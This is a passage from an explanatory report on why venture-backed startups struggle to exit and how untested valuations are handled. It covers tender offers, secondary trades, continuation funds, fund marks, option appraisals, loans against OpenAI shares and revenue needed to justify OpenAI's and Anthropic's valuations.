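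When one AI startup buys from another, its investors' money can become the seller's revenue. Cursor once accounted for 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue, according to a source cited by Bao, and OpenAI estimated that Cursor would bring it more than $1 billion a year. At a gross margin of −23%, Cursor spent $123 on serving customers for every $100 they paid, so investors covered at least 19% of those costs. If Cursor had that margin when it provided 45% of Anthropic's revenue, and investors' money covered 19% of its payments to Anthropic, about 8% of Anthropic's revenue would have been venture capital raised by Cursor.

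That figure is rough because it combines numbers from different dates, and it would be higher if many of Cursor's customers were startups spending investors' money themselves. It suggests that most of the money came from people who wanted the product, although they got it at a discount.

A proper answer for the whole industry would require each company's revenue broken down by customer, including which customers share an investor with the company, how much of those customers' spending is funded by their own sales, and whether they keep buying at prices above cost. Even companies that file public accounts don't disclose this. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 relationships with suppliers, investors and hosts. Only four appeared by name in both the prospectus and the partner's filings. Anthropic had committed about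 $11.6 billion to the computing company Akamai, which its prospectus didn't name, and Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes differed by $15.7 billion.

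## Why exits are scarce, and what stands in for them

At the end of September 2026, the United States had 992 unicorns with a combined headline valuation of $5.7 trillion. Only 18 companies had gone public in the previous three months, according to NVCA, the American venture industry's trade association. At that pace, it would take about 14 years to list all 992, even if every company that went public were a unicorn.

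Stanford, Zheng and Gao (2026), in *Q2 2026 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor*, add up what venture-backed American companies were worth when they listed or found a buyer:

| Period | Exit value |
|---|---|
| 2021 | $865 billion |
| 2022 | $152 billion |
| 2023 | $117 billion |
| 2024 | $155 billion |
| 2025 | $284 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $2,188 billion |
| First half of 2026, without SpaceX's listing and its purchase of xAI | About $250 billion |

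PitchBook's Emily Zheng told Garfinkle in November that, excluding the very largest listings, exit value in 2026 was still as constrained as it had been every year since the pandemic. Most of the year's listings had been in health care, and few had been fast-growing technology companies.

The first-half figures look a little better, since $250 billion in six months is nearly as much as in all of 2025. Zheng's colleagues Granda, Rolfes and Wilkins (2026), in *Q2 2026 Global Unicorn Tracker*, believe a slow recovery has begun. Leaving out SpaceX and xAI, they count $171 billion of unicorn exits worldwide in the half-year. But the world's remaining unicorns had a combined headline valuation of $8.2 trillion, so at that rate it would take 24 years for all of them to exit.

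Acquisitions are much more common than listings. *The FTC and DOJ want to rewrite merger filing rules*, by the startup lobbying group Engine, cites an analysis of about 12,000 startups between 2002 and 2020, of which 61% were acquired, 35% failed and 4% listed. Carta's *For startups seeking an exit in 2026, AI-powered growth is the difference* (2026) counts 421 acquisitions in the first half of 2026 among startups that use the firm's software, a record for a first half. Plenty of startups can therefore find a buyer, but it is much harder to find one who will pay what the latest investors hoped for.

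Limited partners have felt the shortage of exits most directly. Since 2022 they have paid venture funds $169 billion more than they have received, according to PitchBook's *2026 US Venture Capital Outlook*. A common measure divides the cash a fund has returned by the cash its limited partners have paid in, and excludes the paper value of unsold shares. GamesBeat reports that the median ratio is below 1 for North American funds started over the past decade. A ratio below 1 is normal for a young fund, but funds from 2016 and 2017 are near the end of their planned ten years.

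### Private money in place of a listing

Companies used to go public partly because private investors couldn't supply enough money. That has changed for the largest companies. In June 2026, SpaceX raised $75 billion in the largest IPO in history, but OpenAI had raised $122 billion privately three months earlier.

*The Deregulation of the Private Equity Markets and the Decline in IPOs* (Ewens and Farre-Mensa, 2018) traces part of the change to the National Securities Markets Improvement Act, an American law of October 1996. Before then, a startup that sold shares to investors in ten states had to comply with ten sets of state rules. A venture fund with more than 100 investors had to register and disclose its holdings, much as a mutual fund does. The law exempted many private share sales from the state rules and let funds take more than 100 investors without registering if all of them were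 institutions or wealthy individuals.

The internet boom could also explain a rise in private fundraising after 1996, so Ewens and Farre-Mensa compared startups raising a Series C or later with younger startups. Both groups raised money during the boom, but the older startups needed larger sums from more investors, so the law should have helped them more.

Between 1994 and 1998, the chance that a round included an investor from another state rose by 4.5 percentage points more for late-stage rounds than for early ones, and the chance that a round was very large rose by 6.2 points more. Funds that invested in late-stage startups grew 40% more than funds that invested in early ones. The out-of-state effect came from states whose rules had differed most from other states' rules, as expected if the law was responsible. When the researchers pretended that the law had passed one or two years earlier,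 the effect disappeared.

Private investors then took over much of the funding that public markets had provided. Among startups that raised more than $150 million within seven years, 83% of those first funded before 1997 went public in that time, compared with 42% of those first funded later. NBER's *Regulatory Changes, Private Equity Markets, and the Decline of IPOs* (2020) also reports that 26% of startups first funded in 1994 went public, compared with 2% to 3% of those first funded in 2000 or later. The median time from first venture funding to IPO grew from about four years to seven.

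The law can't account for all of that drop. The careful comparison measures fundraising, which is less closely linked to listings. Startups funded in 1994 were also ready to list during the internet boom, while those funded in 2000 matured after the crash. Ewens and Farre-Mensa call the law one cause among several. Another explanation, which LexBlog sets out, is that small listed companies now struggle more against large competitors, so owners of small companies would rather sell to a large one than list.

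Founders may also keep their companies private because they want to. This is hard to test, because the founders with the most power over their investors tend to run the best companies, which are also the most likely to list. Ewens and Farre-Mensa got around this problem by looking at state pension funds, which invest in venture capital and often favour local firms. Where and when these funds had more money and more politically appointed board members, founders gave up less of their companies in the first round, for reasons unrelated to the quality of those companies. Founders who kept larger stakes for this reason were less likely to have listed or sold their companies seven or ten years later.

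Some founders could have an exit but don't want one, mostly because they would lose control. Their investors and many of their employees do want one. The founders' reluctance weakens the fourth premise of the argument against funding rounds, that founders chase the next round because exits are rare. According to Mills, the payments company Stripe told its investors in August 2026 that staying private let it fund acquisitions and long-term investments without diluting their stakes.

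AI may push the largest companies back towards public markets. Mauboussin and Callahan (2026), in *Public to Private Equity in the United States*, point out that young companies needed less capital before generative AI, so private investors could usually supply it. OpenAI and Anthropic spend on a scale that few private investors can support for long, and both have filed to go public.

### Merger control and interest rates

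American regulators challenged only three acquisitions of startups between 2012 and 2019. Under President Biden, they sued to block more of them and settled fewer cases, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *The Impact of Antitrust Enforcement on Startup Exits*. Broughman, Wansley and Weinstein (2025) argue that startups that couldn't be acquired stayed private instead of going public. Acquisitions fell, and the startups found other ways to raise money and let shareholders sell, according to a summary of their paper in freewritings.law's *No Exit Other Reasons to Stay Private* (2025).

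Weaker antitrust enforcement doesn't necessarily bring more exits, though. In *The Effect of Antitrust Enforcement on Venture Capital Investments*, Zhang (2023) found that after the US Justice Department closed several antitrust field offices in 2013, nearby startups attracted less venture money and had fewer successful exits, mainly in industries with a few dominant companies. Perhaps a dominant company with less to fear from regulators finds it cheaper to drive a startup out of business than to buy it.

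By mid-2026 merger enforcement was easing, and a court had struck down merger filing forms from the Biden years. Acquisitions picked up, but listings by technology companies mostly didn't. Merger control probably explains some of the shortage of exits between 2021 and 2024, but little of it now.

More simply, higher interest rates reduce what buyers will pay for a startup. The yield on ten-year US government bonds after inflation rose from about −1% in late 2021 to 2.4% in August 2026. A buyer who expects a startup to be worth $10 billion in ten years and wants a return of 8% a year would pay $4.6 billion today. If the required return rose by the same 3.4 percentage points, to 11.4%, the buyer would pay only $3.4 billion.

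Higher interest rates are a good explanation for why companies priced in 2021 can't find buyers at their old valuations, but they don't explain the scarcity of exits among AI companies well, because those companies' valuations rose anyway. American share indexes were also near record highs in mid-2026, which would normally encourage companies to list.

### How an up-round makes an exit harder

Suppose each new investor in a company hopes to triple its money. The company is valued at $1 billion and then raises again after one year and after two, each time at 2.2 times the previous price. Granda and colleagues give 2.2 as the median step-up for unicorns that raised in the first half of 2026, and one year as the median wait. Ignoring new shares, the exit that would satisfy the newest investor grows quickly:

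| Round | Headline valuation | Exit that triples the newest investor's money |
|---|---|---|
| First | $1.0 billion | $3.0 billion |
| A year later | $2.2 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Two years later | $4.8 billion | $14.5 billion |

Excluding xAI, corporate buyers paid an average of about $3.2 billion for the unicorns they acquired in the first half of 2026. An offer of that size would have delighted the company's first investor, but the third-round investor would only get its money back, through the liquidation preference, and may have the right to block the sale. If it blocks the sale, the company has to keep growing until it can list or find one of the few buyers who can pay $14.5 billion. It will probably need another round to do so, which raises the exit price it needs again.

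Listings and acquisitions were plentiful in 2021, but Stanford and colleagues write that many unicorns raised more private money instead, probably at higher valuations than an exit would have given them. By the end of 2025, 41% of American unicorns had last raised money in 2022 or earlier, according to PitchBook-NVCA (2026). Isabelle Freidheim, an investor, told Carta that most such companies aren't bad businesses. They are often profitable but grow too slowly for their old valuations.

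AI companies are further raising the exit value that late-stage investors need. The median pre-money valuation in American rounds at Series D or later rose from $850 million in 2025 to just over $2 billion in the first half of 2026, so an investor that wants to triple its money needs an exit of more than $6 billion. PitchBook's *A Fork in the Road* (2025) had already called the exit hurdles for these rounds exceptionally large, when the median AI company at that stage was valued at about three times its non-AI peers.

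If a company grows as fast as its valuation, a $14.5 billion exit may be reasonable. Investors can also accept a smaller gain. Ten of the 15 unicorns that exited in the third quarter did so below their last private valuation, according to EconoTimes' *Most Unicorn Exit Valuations Were Below Latest Private Financing Valuations* (2026), so shareholders do sometimes accept a lower price.

### Tender offers

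In August 2025 OpenAI let employees and investors sell shares in a tender offer that valued the company at $500 billion, up from $300 billion, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Tech Exits in H1 2025* (2025). The design software company Canva arranged a share sale at a valuation of $42 billion. Stripe's employees could sell shares in February 2026 at a valuation of $159 billion, up from $91.5 billion a year earlier.

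The sellers get cash and the company usually gets none. LPs benefit only if their fund is allowed to sell and chooses to.

A tender price is better evidence than a funding-round price in one way. Employees mostly sell common stock, which has no liquidation preference, so the buyer isn't paying for protection that other shares lack. But the company generally chooses the buyers and agrees on the price with them. Employees who think the price is too low can keep their shares but can't look for a higher bid, and outsiders who think it is too high have no part in the sale.

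A tender price can be far from what other buyers will pay. The cryptocurrency company Ripple held a tender offer in March 2026, and by the end of June its shares were trading elsewhere at a price that valued the company at $19.8 billion. Granda and colleagues describe that as well under the tender and half the valuation of its last round. Some of the difference may reflect what happened to Ripple in between.

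### Secondary markets and special-purpose vehicles

Shareholders can also sell privately through brokers and trading platforms, if the company lets them. Granda and colleagues count $8.9 billion of such trades in unicorn shares between the start of 2024 and mid-2026, about a thousandth of the unicorns' combined headline valuation. In the latest quarter, the 20 largest companies accounted for 70% of the value traded, so most unicorns have hardly any secondary market.

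For the largest companies, these trades test the last round's price. Granda and colleagues compared secondary prices with last-round prices for 18 of them. Nine traded above their last-round price and nine below, and the median company traded almost exactly at it. Anthropic traded 32% above the price of its May round, and OpenAI about 1% above that of its March round. The expense software company Ramp raised money at a $44 billion valuation on 4 June, and within a month its shares were trading almost 14% lower.

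But some quoted prices don't come from recent trades. SpaceX agreed on 16 June to buy Cursor for $60 billion. Cursor's secondary valuation was $36.3 billion that day and drifted down to $32.8 billion by the end of the month, because nobody had traded the shares since April.

Many smaller investors buy through a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a company that exists only to hold shares in one startup. The organiser buys the shares and sells stakes in the vehicle, usually for a fee. If the fee is 5%, someone who puts in $105 gets $100 worth of shares. The $100 goes to whoever sold the shares, or to the startup if the vehicle bought new ones in a funding round. SPV investors rarely see the startup's accounts, so a high SPV price is better evidence that the startup is well known than that it is valuable.

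### Continuation funds

A venture fund nearing the end of its life can sell its stake in a company to a continuation fund, which is a new fund run by the same managers. The old fund's limited partners can take cash or move their stake into the new fund. The cash comes from the new fund's investors, and the company's founders and employees usually get none of it.

Suppose a fund bought a stake for $20 million and sells it to a continuation fund for $100 million. At the usual 20%, the managers may collect $16 million of the $80 million profit as carried interest. They can also charge a fee on the new fund, which at 2% would be $2 million a year. These payments give them a strong incentive to complete the deal. Because they manage both funds, they also have a duty to get a high price for the sellers and a low one for the buyers.

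The price is evidence of what the assets are worth if an independent investor negotiates it and puts in much of the money, but not if the managers set it themselves. In March 2026, the US Department of Labor proposed a rule on the investments that retirement plans can safely offer. One of its examples of an unsuitable investment is a continuation fund that deals with the manager's affiliates and relies on the manager's own valuations, according to an article in Stanford and colleagues' report.

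### Licensing the technology and hiring the founders

A large company can get most of what it wants from a startup without buying it. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of the founders and most of the staff of Inflection, a chatbot company, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license its technology. Google made a similar deal with Character.AI that August. In July 2025 Google paid $2.4 billion to license technology from the coding company Windsurf and hire key people. Nvidia licensed chip technology from Groq in December 2025 and hired its founder.

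The licence fee goes to the startup, which can pass it on to shareholders. If it pays out $500 million in the same order as in a sale, and its investors hold $400 million of liquidation preferences, common stockholders get at most $100 million. The founders may not mind, because the large company can pay them separately through salaries and new shares. Employees it doesn't hire don't get this pay, and their shares are in a company that has lost its founders.

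These deals are a weak test of a headline valuation. Inflection's investors had valued it at $4 billion in 2023, about six times what Microsoft paid, but Inflection still existed after the deal and could sell other things. Meta paid $14.8 billion in 2025 for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies training data, and hired its founder. That price implies a valuation of about $30 billion, but Meta presumably paid part of it to get the founder.

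Avoiding a merger review may be part of the appeal. ProMarket's *Antitrust's Hydraulic Effects on Startups* (2026) warns that if regulators discourage both acquisitions and listings, some startups will turn to new structures that could reduce competition and transparency. Lighter enforcement should then make ordinary acquisitions more attractive, and there are signs of this. According to PitchBook, Nvidia was in talks to buy Reflection AI and Amazon to buy Decart in October 2026. PitchBook's analysts expect AI companies to exit mostly through acquisitions.

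### Founders who sell some shares early

Investors sometimes let a founder sell shares long before an exit because it makes the founder more willing to take risks. Suppose a founder owns 20% of a startup and receives an offer of $200 million for the company. The founder would get $40 million by accepting. Carrying on offers a 25% chance of selling for $2 billion later and a 75% chance of ending with nothing. That makes the founder's stake worth $100 million on average, but somebody with no savings might sensibly take the $40 million. A founder who has already sold $5 million of shares can more easily turn the offer down.

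Regular sales can have the opposite effect. A founder might hold a stake worth $100 million at the headline price and sell a tenth of the remaining stake in each round, while the share price doubles between rounds. The first sale brings in $10 million, the second $18 million and the third about $32 million. The founder keeps this total of about $60 million even if the company later fails. Every increase in the headline valuation raises the next payment, whether or not the company is worth more.

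In the simplified version of Stein's model, regular sales raise the weight the founder gives to the next round's price, which leads to more inflation. A single modest sale may lower that weight, because a founder who can pay the mortgage has less to fear from a down round. The effect therefore depends on the size of the sale and on whether the founder expects to sell again.

There is little direct evidence on startups. Ertimur and colleagues' finding about lockups suggests that a chance to sell affects what listed companies report. Stripe looks like the opposite case, with large tender offers and a long-term outlook, but it could probably be patient even if none of its shareholders had been able to sell, because it doesn't depend on the next round. Its free cash flow grew by 43% in the first half of 2026, and its share count is lower than it was three years ago.

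## What happens to a valuation that no sale tests

Long before an exit, a fund has to value its private shares for quarterly reports to its investors, an employer has to price its employees' options, and a lender has to decide how much to lend against a stake. All three usually start from the valuation in the last funding round.

### Marks and why they lag

Investment funds generally have to carry their holdings at fair value, the price they could expect from an orderly sale on the reporting date. For a listed share, that is the closing price. For a startup, the fund's managers estimate it from the last round, the company's results and the prices of similar companies. Outside consultants and auditors increasingly take part, according to *Do Private Equity Funds Manipulate Reported Returns?* (Brown, Gredil and Kaplan, 2016), but the process is still subjective and relies on data from the companies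 themselves.

These marks lag because little happens between rounds to justify a specific change. The fund that bought shares in the invented company at $10 each might report a $20 million stake every quarter for eighteen months while the company's revenue grows steadily, then report $48 million as soon as somebody pays $24 a share. If customers start to leave a month later, the mark could stay at $48 million for another eighteen months.

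The best evidence comes from American mutual funds, which publish their holdings every quarter. *Private Company Valuations by Mutual Funds* (Agarwal, Barber and colleagues) covers the values that 235 funds assigned to their shares in 199 private companies between 2010 and 2018. These values stayed the same from one quarter to the next 46% of the time. The companies held 96 new rounds, at an average share price 47% above the previous round, and only six were at a lower price. By the end of the quarter after a new round, funds had valued about 60% of their older shares at exactly the new price, even though the new shares had different terms.

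A later paper by the same team, *Do investors overvalue startups?*, finds that funds marked these older shares 43% above what a model of their terms implied. A discussant's response, ABFER's *Do Investors Overvalue Startups?* (2024), questions some of the model's assumptions. Agarwal and colleagues report that the gap shrank after down rounds and as a listing approached. Preferred stock usually converts into common stock in a listing, which makes the shares more alike, so the gap could shrink before a listing even if funds became no more careful.

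Funds run by different firms also mark the same share differently on the same date. On average, their marks differed by about as much as $19 and $22 do, and in one case in ten by at least as much as $17 and $24 do. Funds run by the same firm almost always used the same mark, probably because one committee sets all their marks. In a single quarter, funds' marks on one class of WeWork shares implied company valuations of $41 billion, $30 billion and $25 billion, according to the Kenan Institute, a research centre at the University of North Carolina.

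Such differences can arise without manipulation. Larger fund firms, and those with more money in startups, updated their marks more often, which suggests they had better information or more staff. In the version published in 2023, Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that firms adjusted marks strategically.

Agarwal and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Imbierowicz and Rauch, which found that mutual funds price unicorns partly on the valuations of similar companies. A funding round at a generous valuation for one AI startup could therefore raise the values that funds assign to its competitors, even if those competitors sold no shares.

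When a mutual fund is late to update a startup's valuation, some investors gain at the expense of others, because they buy and sell shares in the fund at its reported value. Suppose a fund reports assets of $100 million, including a $10 million stake in a startup that is worth only $2 million. If investors who own half the fund leave before the markdown, they take $50 million. The remaining investors are left with $42 million in assets, a loss of 16%. If the fund had marked down the stake before anyone left, every investor would have lost 8%.

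The Firsthand Technology Value Fund faced a similar threat. It had nearly 10% of its assets in the solar company SoloPower, and valued that stake at more than four times what it had paid. In December 2010 SoloPower raised money at the same share price as in its previous round, and the fund cut its valuation of the stake by more than 70%. The fund had valued its shares far above the last price anyone had paid, and the new round removed the justification. The fund became closed-end the following year, so investors could no longer redeem their shares for cash.

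Funds sometimes lower their marks without waiting for a new round. In an undated comment on a falling market, Forge's *using mutual fund marks in private market investing* reported that more than half of mutual funds' marks were below the last round's price. Forge runs a marketplace for private shares, so it benefits if investors want such data.

A high valuation can also raise the profits that a listed investor reports. Google recorded a $99 billion gain on its equity investments in the second quarter of 2026, mainly from Anthropic and SpaceX, according to Newcomer. SpaceX's shares were trading publicly by the end of that quarter, but Anthropic's were not.

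### Marks while raising a new fund

Venture capitalists have a stronger reason than mutual funds to overstate the value of their holdings, since they usually raise their next fund before they exit most of the current one's investments. In a 2013 speech, Bruce Karpati, who led the SEC's enforcement unit for asset managers, said the agency had seen managers write up assets while raising money and write them down soon afterwards.

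In *Interim Fund Performance and Fundraising in Private Equity*, Barber and Yasuda rank more than 800 American venture and buyout funds raised between 1993 and 2009, comparing each fund's results so far with those of funds started in the same year. Managers of top-quarter venture funds raised another fund at 4.5 times the rate of managers of bottom-quarter ones. A fund's rank also tended to peak around the time its managers raised their next one and fall afterwards.

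The peak may arise innocently if managers sell their best company and then approach investors while the success is fresh. To test this, Barber and Yasuda looked separately at funds that had sold few companies. Among these, well-regarded managers showed no clear peak, but small, young or less successful ones did, and larger and more frequent markdowns followed, which looks like inflation. However, only buyout funds showed statistically reliable evidence that someone who bought in at the reported value would later have lost out.

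Brown and colleagues studied 2,071 funds and also found signs that weak managers inflated their valuations. Among managers who never raised another fund, reported returns fell late in the fund's life, as would happen if they had exaggerated in a last attempt to attract money. But managers who reported aggressive valuations were less likely to raise a new fund, and the best-performing funds seemed to report values that were too low. Their managers may have wanted to avoid looking dishonest if a company later did badly.

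The disagreement is mainly about ordinary, successful managers. Brown and colleagues find that these managers' returns shrink after fundraising but remain above those of comparable investments. They argue that earlier tests could show a false decline, because errors in measuring a fund's returns are related to its past cash flows. They also suggest that another reason for the write-offs after fundraising may be that managers give the new fund the time and money they used to spend on the old fund's companies.

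These findings count against applying Stein's model to fund managers. If every manager had to inflate results and LPs adjusted for it, the best managers wouldn't understate theirs. LPs can also check managers' figures. Brown and colleagues cite a survey of more than 200 LPs in which over 90% calculated managers' past performance themselves, though only 30% made their own estimates of what unsold companies were worth.

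A manager who needs a better record can also encourage a company to raise a new round at a higher price. That price justifies a higher mark, and neither study would count the increase as manipulation unless the mark later fell.

LPs who can't wait for exits sometimes sell their stakes in venture funds. In 2025, such stakes were for sale at a discount (Muppidi, *VC Funds Are for Sale—at a Discount*). A discount may mean that buyers distrust the funds' reported valuations, but even a buyer who believes them would want compensation for years of waiting.

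### What an employee's options are worth

Founders often want a high announced valuation, which helps them recruit, and a low appraisal of their common stock, which lets employees buy shares cheaply.

The appraisal exists because of Section 409A of the American tax code. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, an option's exercise price, which the employee later pays for each share, must be at least the fair market value of the common stock on the day the company grants the option. If the price is lower, the employee, not the company, pays an extra 20% tax plus interest, as Redwood Valuation's *Founder Equity, Stock Options, and the 409A Valuation* explains. If the company hires an independent appraiser, the tax authority can reject the price only if it is "grossly unreasonable".

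a16z's *16 things to know about the 409a valuation* describes three steps. The appraiser estimates the value of the whole company, divides it among the classes of shares, and then reduces the value of the common stock because it is hard to sell. Carta's *A founder’s guide to the 409A valuation* says that companies need a new appraisal at least every 12 months, and sooner if something happens that could change their value.

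A startup that sold preferred stock at $10 a share may tell recruits it is worth $1 billion while its appraiser values the common stock at $4 a share. The startup and the appraiser can both be honest, but recruits who multiply their options by $10 will misjudge an offer.

Two-price rounds make this worse if the higher price affects the appraisal. In Huxiu's *没有产品、没有营收，这家AI公司如何做到51亿美元估值？* (2026), a Chinese translation of a Forbes article, Jaya Gupta of the venture firm Foundation Capital warns that people who join after the announcement may pay an exercise price closer to the high valuation than to the blended one. They would then take more risk for a smaller share of any gain.

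The invented company that sold shares at $10 and then at $40 has a blended price of about $11.80. Suppose it offers a recruit options on shares "worth $200,000", and its appraiser values common stock at half the price of preferred. For each of the two prices, the table shows the recruit's gain if the company uses that price for both calculations. It ignores tax and later dilution.

| | Blended price, $11.80 | Headline price, $40 |
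|---|---|---|
| Options granted | About 17,000 | 5,000 |
| Exercise price | $5.90 | $20 |
| Gain if shares sell for $20 | About $240,000 | Nothing |
| Gain if shares sell for $30 | About $410,000 | $50,000 |
| Gain if shares sell for $60 | About $920,000 | $200,000 |

Jason Woo of Armanino says appraisers should use the blended price, and a careful one would. That lowers the exercise price but doesn't increase the number of options, which the employer may still base on $40. Recruits can protect themselves by asking what percentage of the company they are getting and what the latest appraisal was.

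### Borrowing against unsold shares

Lenders have to be more cautious than recruits. If a company's value doubles, its investors double their money, but someone who lent against its shares gets back only the loan plus interest. If the company fails, the lender may be left with shares that nobody will buy.

In April 2026 the Japanese group SoftBank asked for a $10 billion loan secured on its OpenAI shares, but the lenders couldn't agree what the shares were worth, according to The Next Web's *SoftBank seeks a second $10bn loan against its OpenAI stake*. SoftBank had spent $54.6 billion on the shares, according to The Information, much of it borrowed. In May it reduced the request to as little as $6 billion, according to The Next Web's *SoftBank cuts OpenAI-backed margin loan target by 40% to $6bn* (2026). It got the full $10 billion in August, after promising to cover any shortfall itself.

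At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, SoftBank's whole stake was worth around $110 billion on paper, and the loan was about 9% of that. The lenders' hesitation is weaker evidence against the valuation than this percentage suggests, because SoftBank may have pledged only part of the stake. The Information expected it to borrow against other OpenAI shares later. A lender also cares about the worst case rather than the average. If a stake is equally likely to end up worth $200 billion or $20 billion, $110 billion is a fair price for it, but a lender could safely lend only $20 billion against it.

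The collateral would also be hard to sell. The Next Web compares the loan with one from 2018, when ten banks lent SoftBank $8 billion against its Alibaba shares. Those shares traded in New York, so the banks could have sold them the morning after a default. A lender holding OpenAI shares would have to find a private buyer, probably while OpenAI was in trouble.

SoftBank had also promised to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI in October, and The Information thought it would probably borrow against its existing shares to fund this. A higher price for those shares makes it easier to borrow for the next purchase. That incentive can't have set OpenAI's price alone, because Amazon and Nvidia together put $80 billion into the March round.

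Venture funds borrow on a smaller scale. The warehouse loans in Hornstein's report let a firm buy a stake before it has collected the money from its LPs, who are then supposed to take over the stake. Suppose a firm borrows $50 million to buy a stake in an AI startup, and the startup raises its next round at half the price. The LPs may refuse to pay $50 million for shares that now cost $25 million, but the firm still owes the full amount. Until the LPs take over the stake, the firm has a strong interest in helping the startup avoid a down round.

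### Companies that stop raising

A startup that can't justify its last valuation of $1 billion may be able to avoid getting a new one. The simplest way is to spend less. If it halves its burn rate, its cash will last twice as long, and if it covers its costs, it may never need investors again. Its headline valuation can then stay the same indefinitely, although its growth has probably slowed.

The many unicorns that haven't raised money since 2022 seem to be waiting like this. A company at the 59.1% discount on shares in companies that last raised in 2021 has to become 2.4 times as valuable to get back to its old price. At 20% growth a year, that would take about five years.

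Companies that still need cash can borrow it. Lenders to startups say that a loan dilutes founders less than a sale of shares and may spare them a much lower valuation, according to Heeter in *KKR Has Considered Buying Venture Lender to Expand Startup Debt*. But lenders get paid before shareholders, so if the company later sells for little, the loan leaves even less for holders of common stock.

Existing investors may instead agree to an extension, in which they buy more shares at the old price. This can make sense even if they know the price is too high. Take the fund with 2 million shares marked at $24, and suppose a share is now worth $12. If the fund invests another $5 million at $24, it overpays by $2.5 million, but if that lets it keep the old mark, it avoids reporting a $24 million loss on its existing shares. It can reduce the overpayment by demanding a larger liquidation preference,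 as investors in Tonal and Jokr did. However, an auditor might not accept a price set only by insiders.

Continuation funds can delay the test of a valuation even for a successful company. Lightspeed is selling its OpenAI stake to one, according to The Next Web's *Lightspeed is selling its OpenAI stake to a fund*. Venture firms organise these sales themselves, and the total reached $35 billion in 2025, about twice as much as in 2023. OpenAI's price is easier to check than most because its shares also trade elsewhere.

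A company with no other options has to accept a down round, sell itself cheaply or close. These outcomes give a misleading picture of other companies, because a company that can pay its bills doesn't have to reveal anything.

AI research labs are a large new group of companies whose valuations no sale has tested. In May 2026 Deedy Das of the venture firm Menlo Ventures counted more than 63 "neolabs", young companies that concentrate on research rather than products. They had raised about $48 billion and were worth over $300 billion on paper, according to Huxiu. The average lab had raised about $760 million, enough to pay a research team for years, but the cost of training large models could mean that some need to raise more money much sooner.

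### Working back from the price

The revenue that would justify OpenAI's March valuation and Anthropic's May one, as Peterson calculates it, shows how far anyone can check a price without an exit. The calculation uses a standard formula:

P = sum over years 1 to 10 of [R(t) × m(t) ÷ (1 + r)^t] + R(10) × m(10) × (1 + g) ÷ [(r − g) × (1 + r)^10]

P is the price, R(t) is revenue in year t, and m(t) is the share of that revenue left as free cash after operating costs, taxes and investment. The return investors want is r, and g is yearly growth after year ten. The first part of the formula adds up ten years of cash, discounting later years more heavily. The second part is the value of all the cash after that.

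Revenue starts at the run rate each company reported around the time of its round and grows at a constant rate. In the main case, investors want a 15% annual return, the cash margin rises steadily from −10% to 25%, and growth settles at 2% after year ten. Peterson takes only the price and the starting revenue from the companies, has to assume the other inputs, and solves for revenue in year ten.

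At a 25% margin, the $1.32 trillion of revenue that OpenAI would need that year would leave $330 billion in cash. If that cash then grew by 2% a year forever, all the cash after that year would be worth about $2.6 trillion to investors at that point. Discounted back ten years at 15%, it is worth about $640 billion today, or 75% of the $852 billion price. The share for Anthropic is 74%, so roughly three quarters of the value these investors paid for comes from cash that would arrive more than ten years from now.

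Together the two companies would need $2.79 trillion of revenue in year ten. If investors accept a 10% return and the cash margin reaches 40%, $733 billion is enough. The table shows how the total changes with the assumptions and compares it with a hypothetical $5 trillion of worldwide spending on AI software and services in 2036.

| Assumptions | Combined revenue needed | Share of $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
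| Main case: 15% return, 25% margin | $2.79 trillion | 56% |
| 40% margin | $1.68 trillion | 34% |
| 10% return | $1.21 trillion | 24% |
| 10% return and 40% margin | $0.73 trillion | 15% |
| Main case, counting only half the value after year ten | $4.56 trillion | 91% |

Two investors could agree about a company's future revenue and still disagree about its price, and no revenue announcement could show which of them is right. Suppose both expect OpenAI's revenue to grow steadily to $571 billion in year ten, with a 25% margin. By Peterson's formula, the company is worth $852 billion to an investor who wants a 10% annual return, but only about $380 billion to one who wants 15%.

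Early results do little to settle whether these valuations are right. In the main case, OpenAI's revenue has to grow by 49% a year to justify its valuation, from a $24 billion run rate to about $36 billion after one year. The run rate was already approaching $50 billion by September. Anthropic's revenue has to grow by 41% a year, to about $66 billion, and was already running at $68 billion a year in the third quarter. Both companies were well ahead of schedule, but doubling the starting revenue barely lowers what they need in year ten. They have to keep growing for most of a decade and then stay profitable.

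In the first five years of the main case, OpenAI generates a net $14.6 billion in cash, but the company itself expects to burn $278 billion by the end of 2030. Adding that deficit to the optimistic case raises the revenue OpenAI needs from $347 billion to $443 billion.

A 40% cash margin would also be unusually high. In a rough comparison in Peterson's paper, the software company ServiceNow kept 34.5% of its revenue as cash in 2025, and the consulting firm Accenture kept 15.6%. Subtracting the cost of paying staff in shares lowers those figures to 19.7% and 12.6%. An AI developer that has to keep training new models may struggle to match ServiceNow's margin, let alone exceed it.

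Subscriptions alone wouldn't bring in enough revenue. OpenAI had more than 50 million paying consumers and 9 million business users in February. If those numbers grew to 200 million and 100 million, it would earn $52.8 billion a year from subscriptions at the prices Peterson assumes. Even in the optimistic case, it would need another $295 billion from usage fees or new kinds of business. Peterson considers royalties on drugs and stakes in companies that use AI, but few of the contracts are public. A consulting business as large as Accenture would supply only about 3% of the cash that either company needs in the main case.

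The calculation can rule out some combinations of assumptions. If customers spend only $2 trillion on AI in 2036, the main case would require the two companies to collect 140% of it, which is impossible without other income. At the higher prices under discussion in the autumn, $1.43 trillion for OpenAI and $2 trillion for Anthropic, they would need to collect $5.37 trillion, or 107% of a $5 trillion market. But an investor defending those prices could assume a 10% return and a 40% margin, which would lower the share to 28%.

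## What listings and acquisitions revealed in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 put a public price on one of the two companies in Peterson's calculation. It also required Anthropic to publish its accounts, so outsiders could compare the revenue it had announced with the revenue it had earned.

Before listing in the United States, a company files a Form S-1 with the SEC, disclosing its accounts and a long list of risks. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft in June and published a full version on 26 October. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, noted that the price range, the number of shares and the total of its computing commitments were still blank.

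The accounts in that version stopped at the end of June. Some critics accused Anthropic of hiding a weak third quarter, but Mowshowitz thought 26 days was too little time to prepare the figures properly and expected them in the next version. Anthropic published them a week later, before it set a price. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that quarterly revenue growth had slowed from 144% to 47%.

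### Announced run rates and filed revenue

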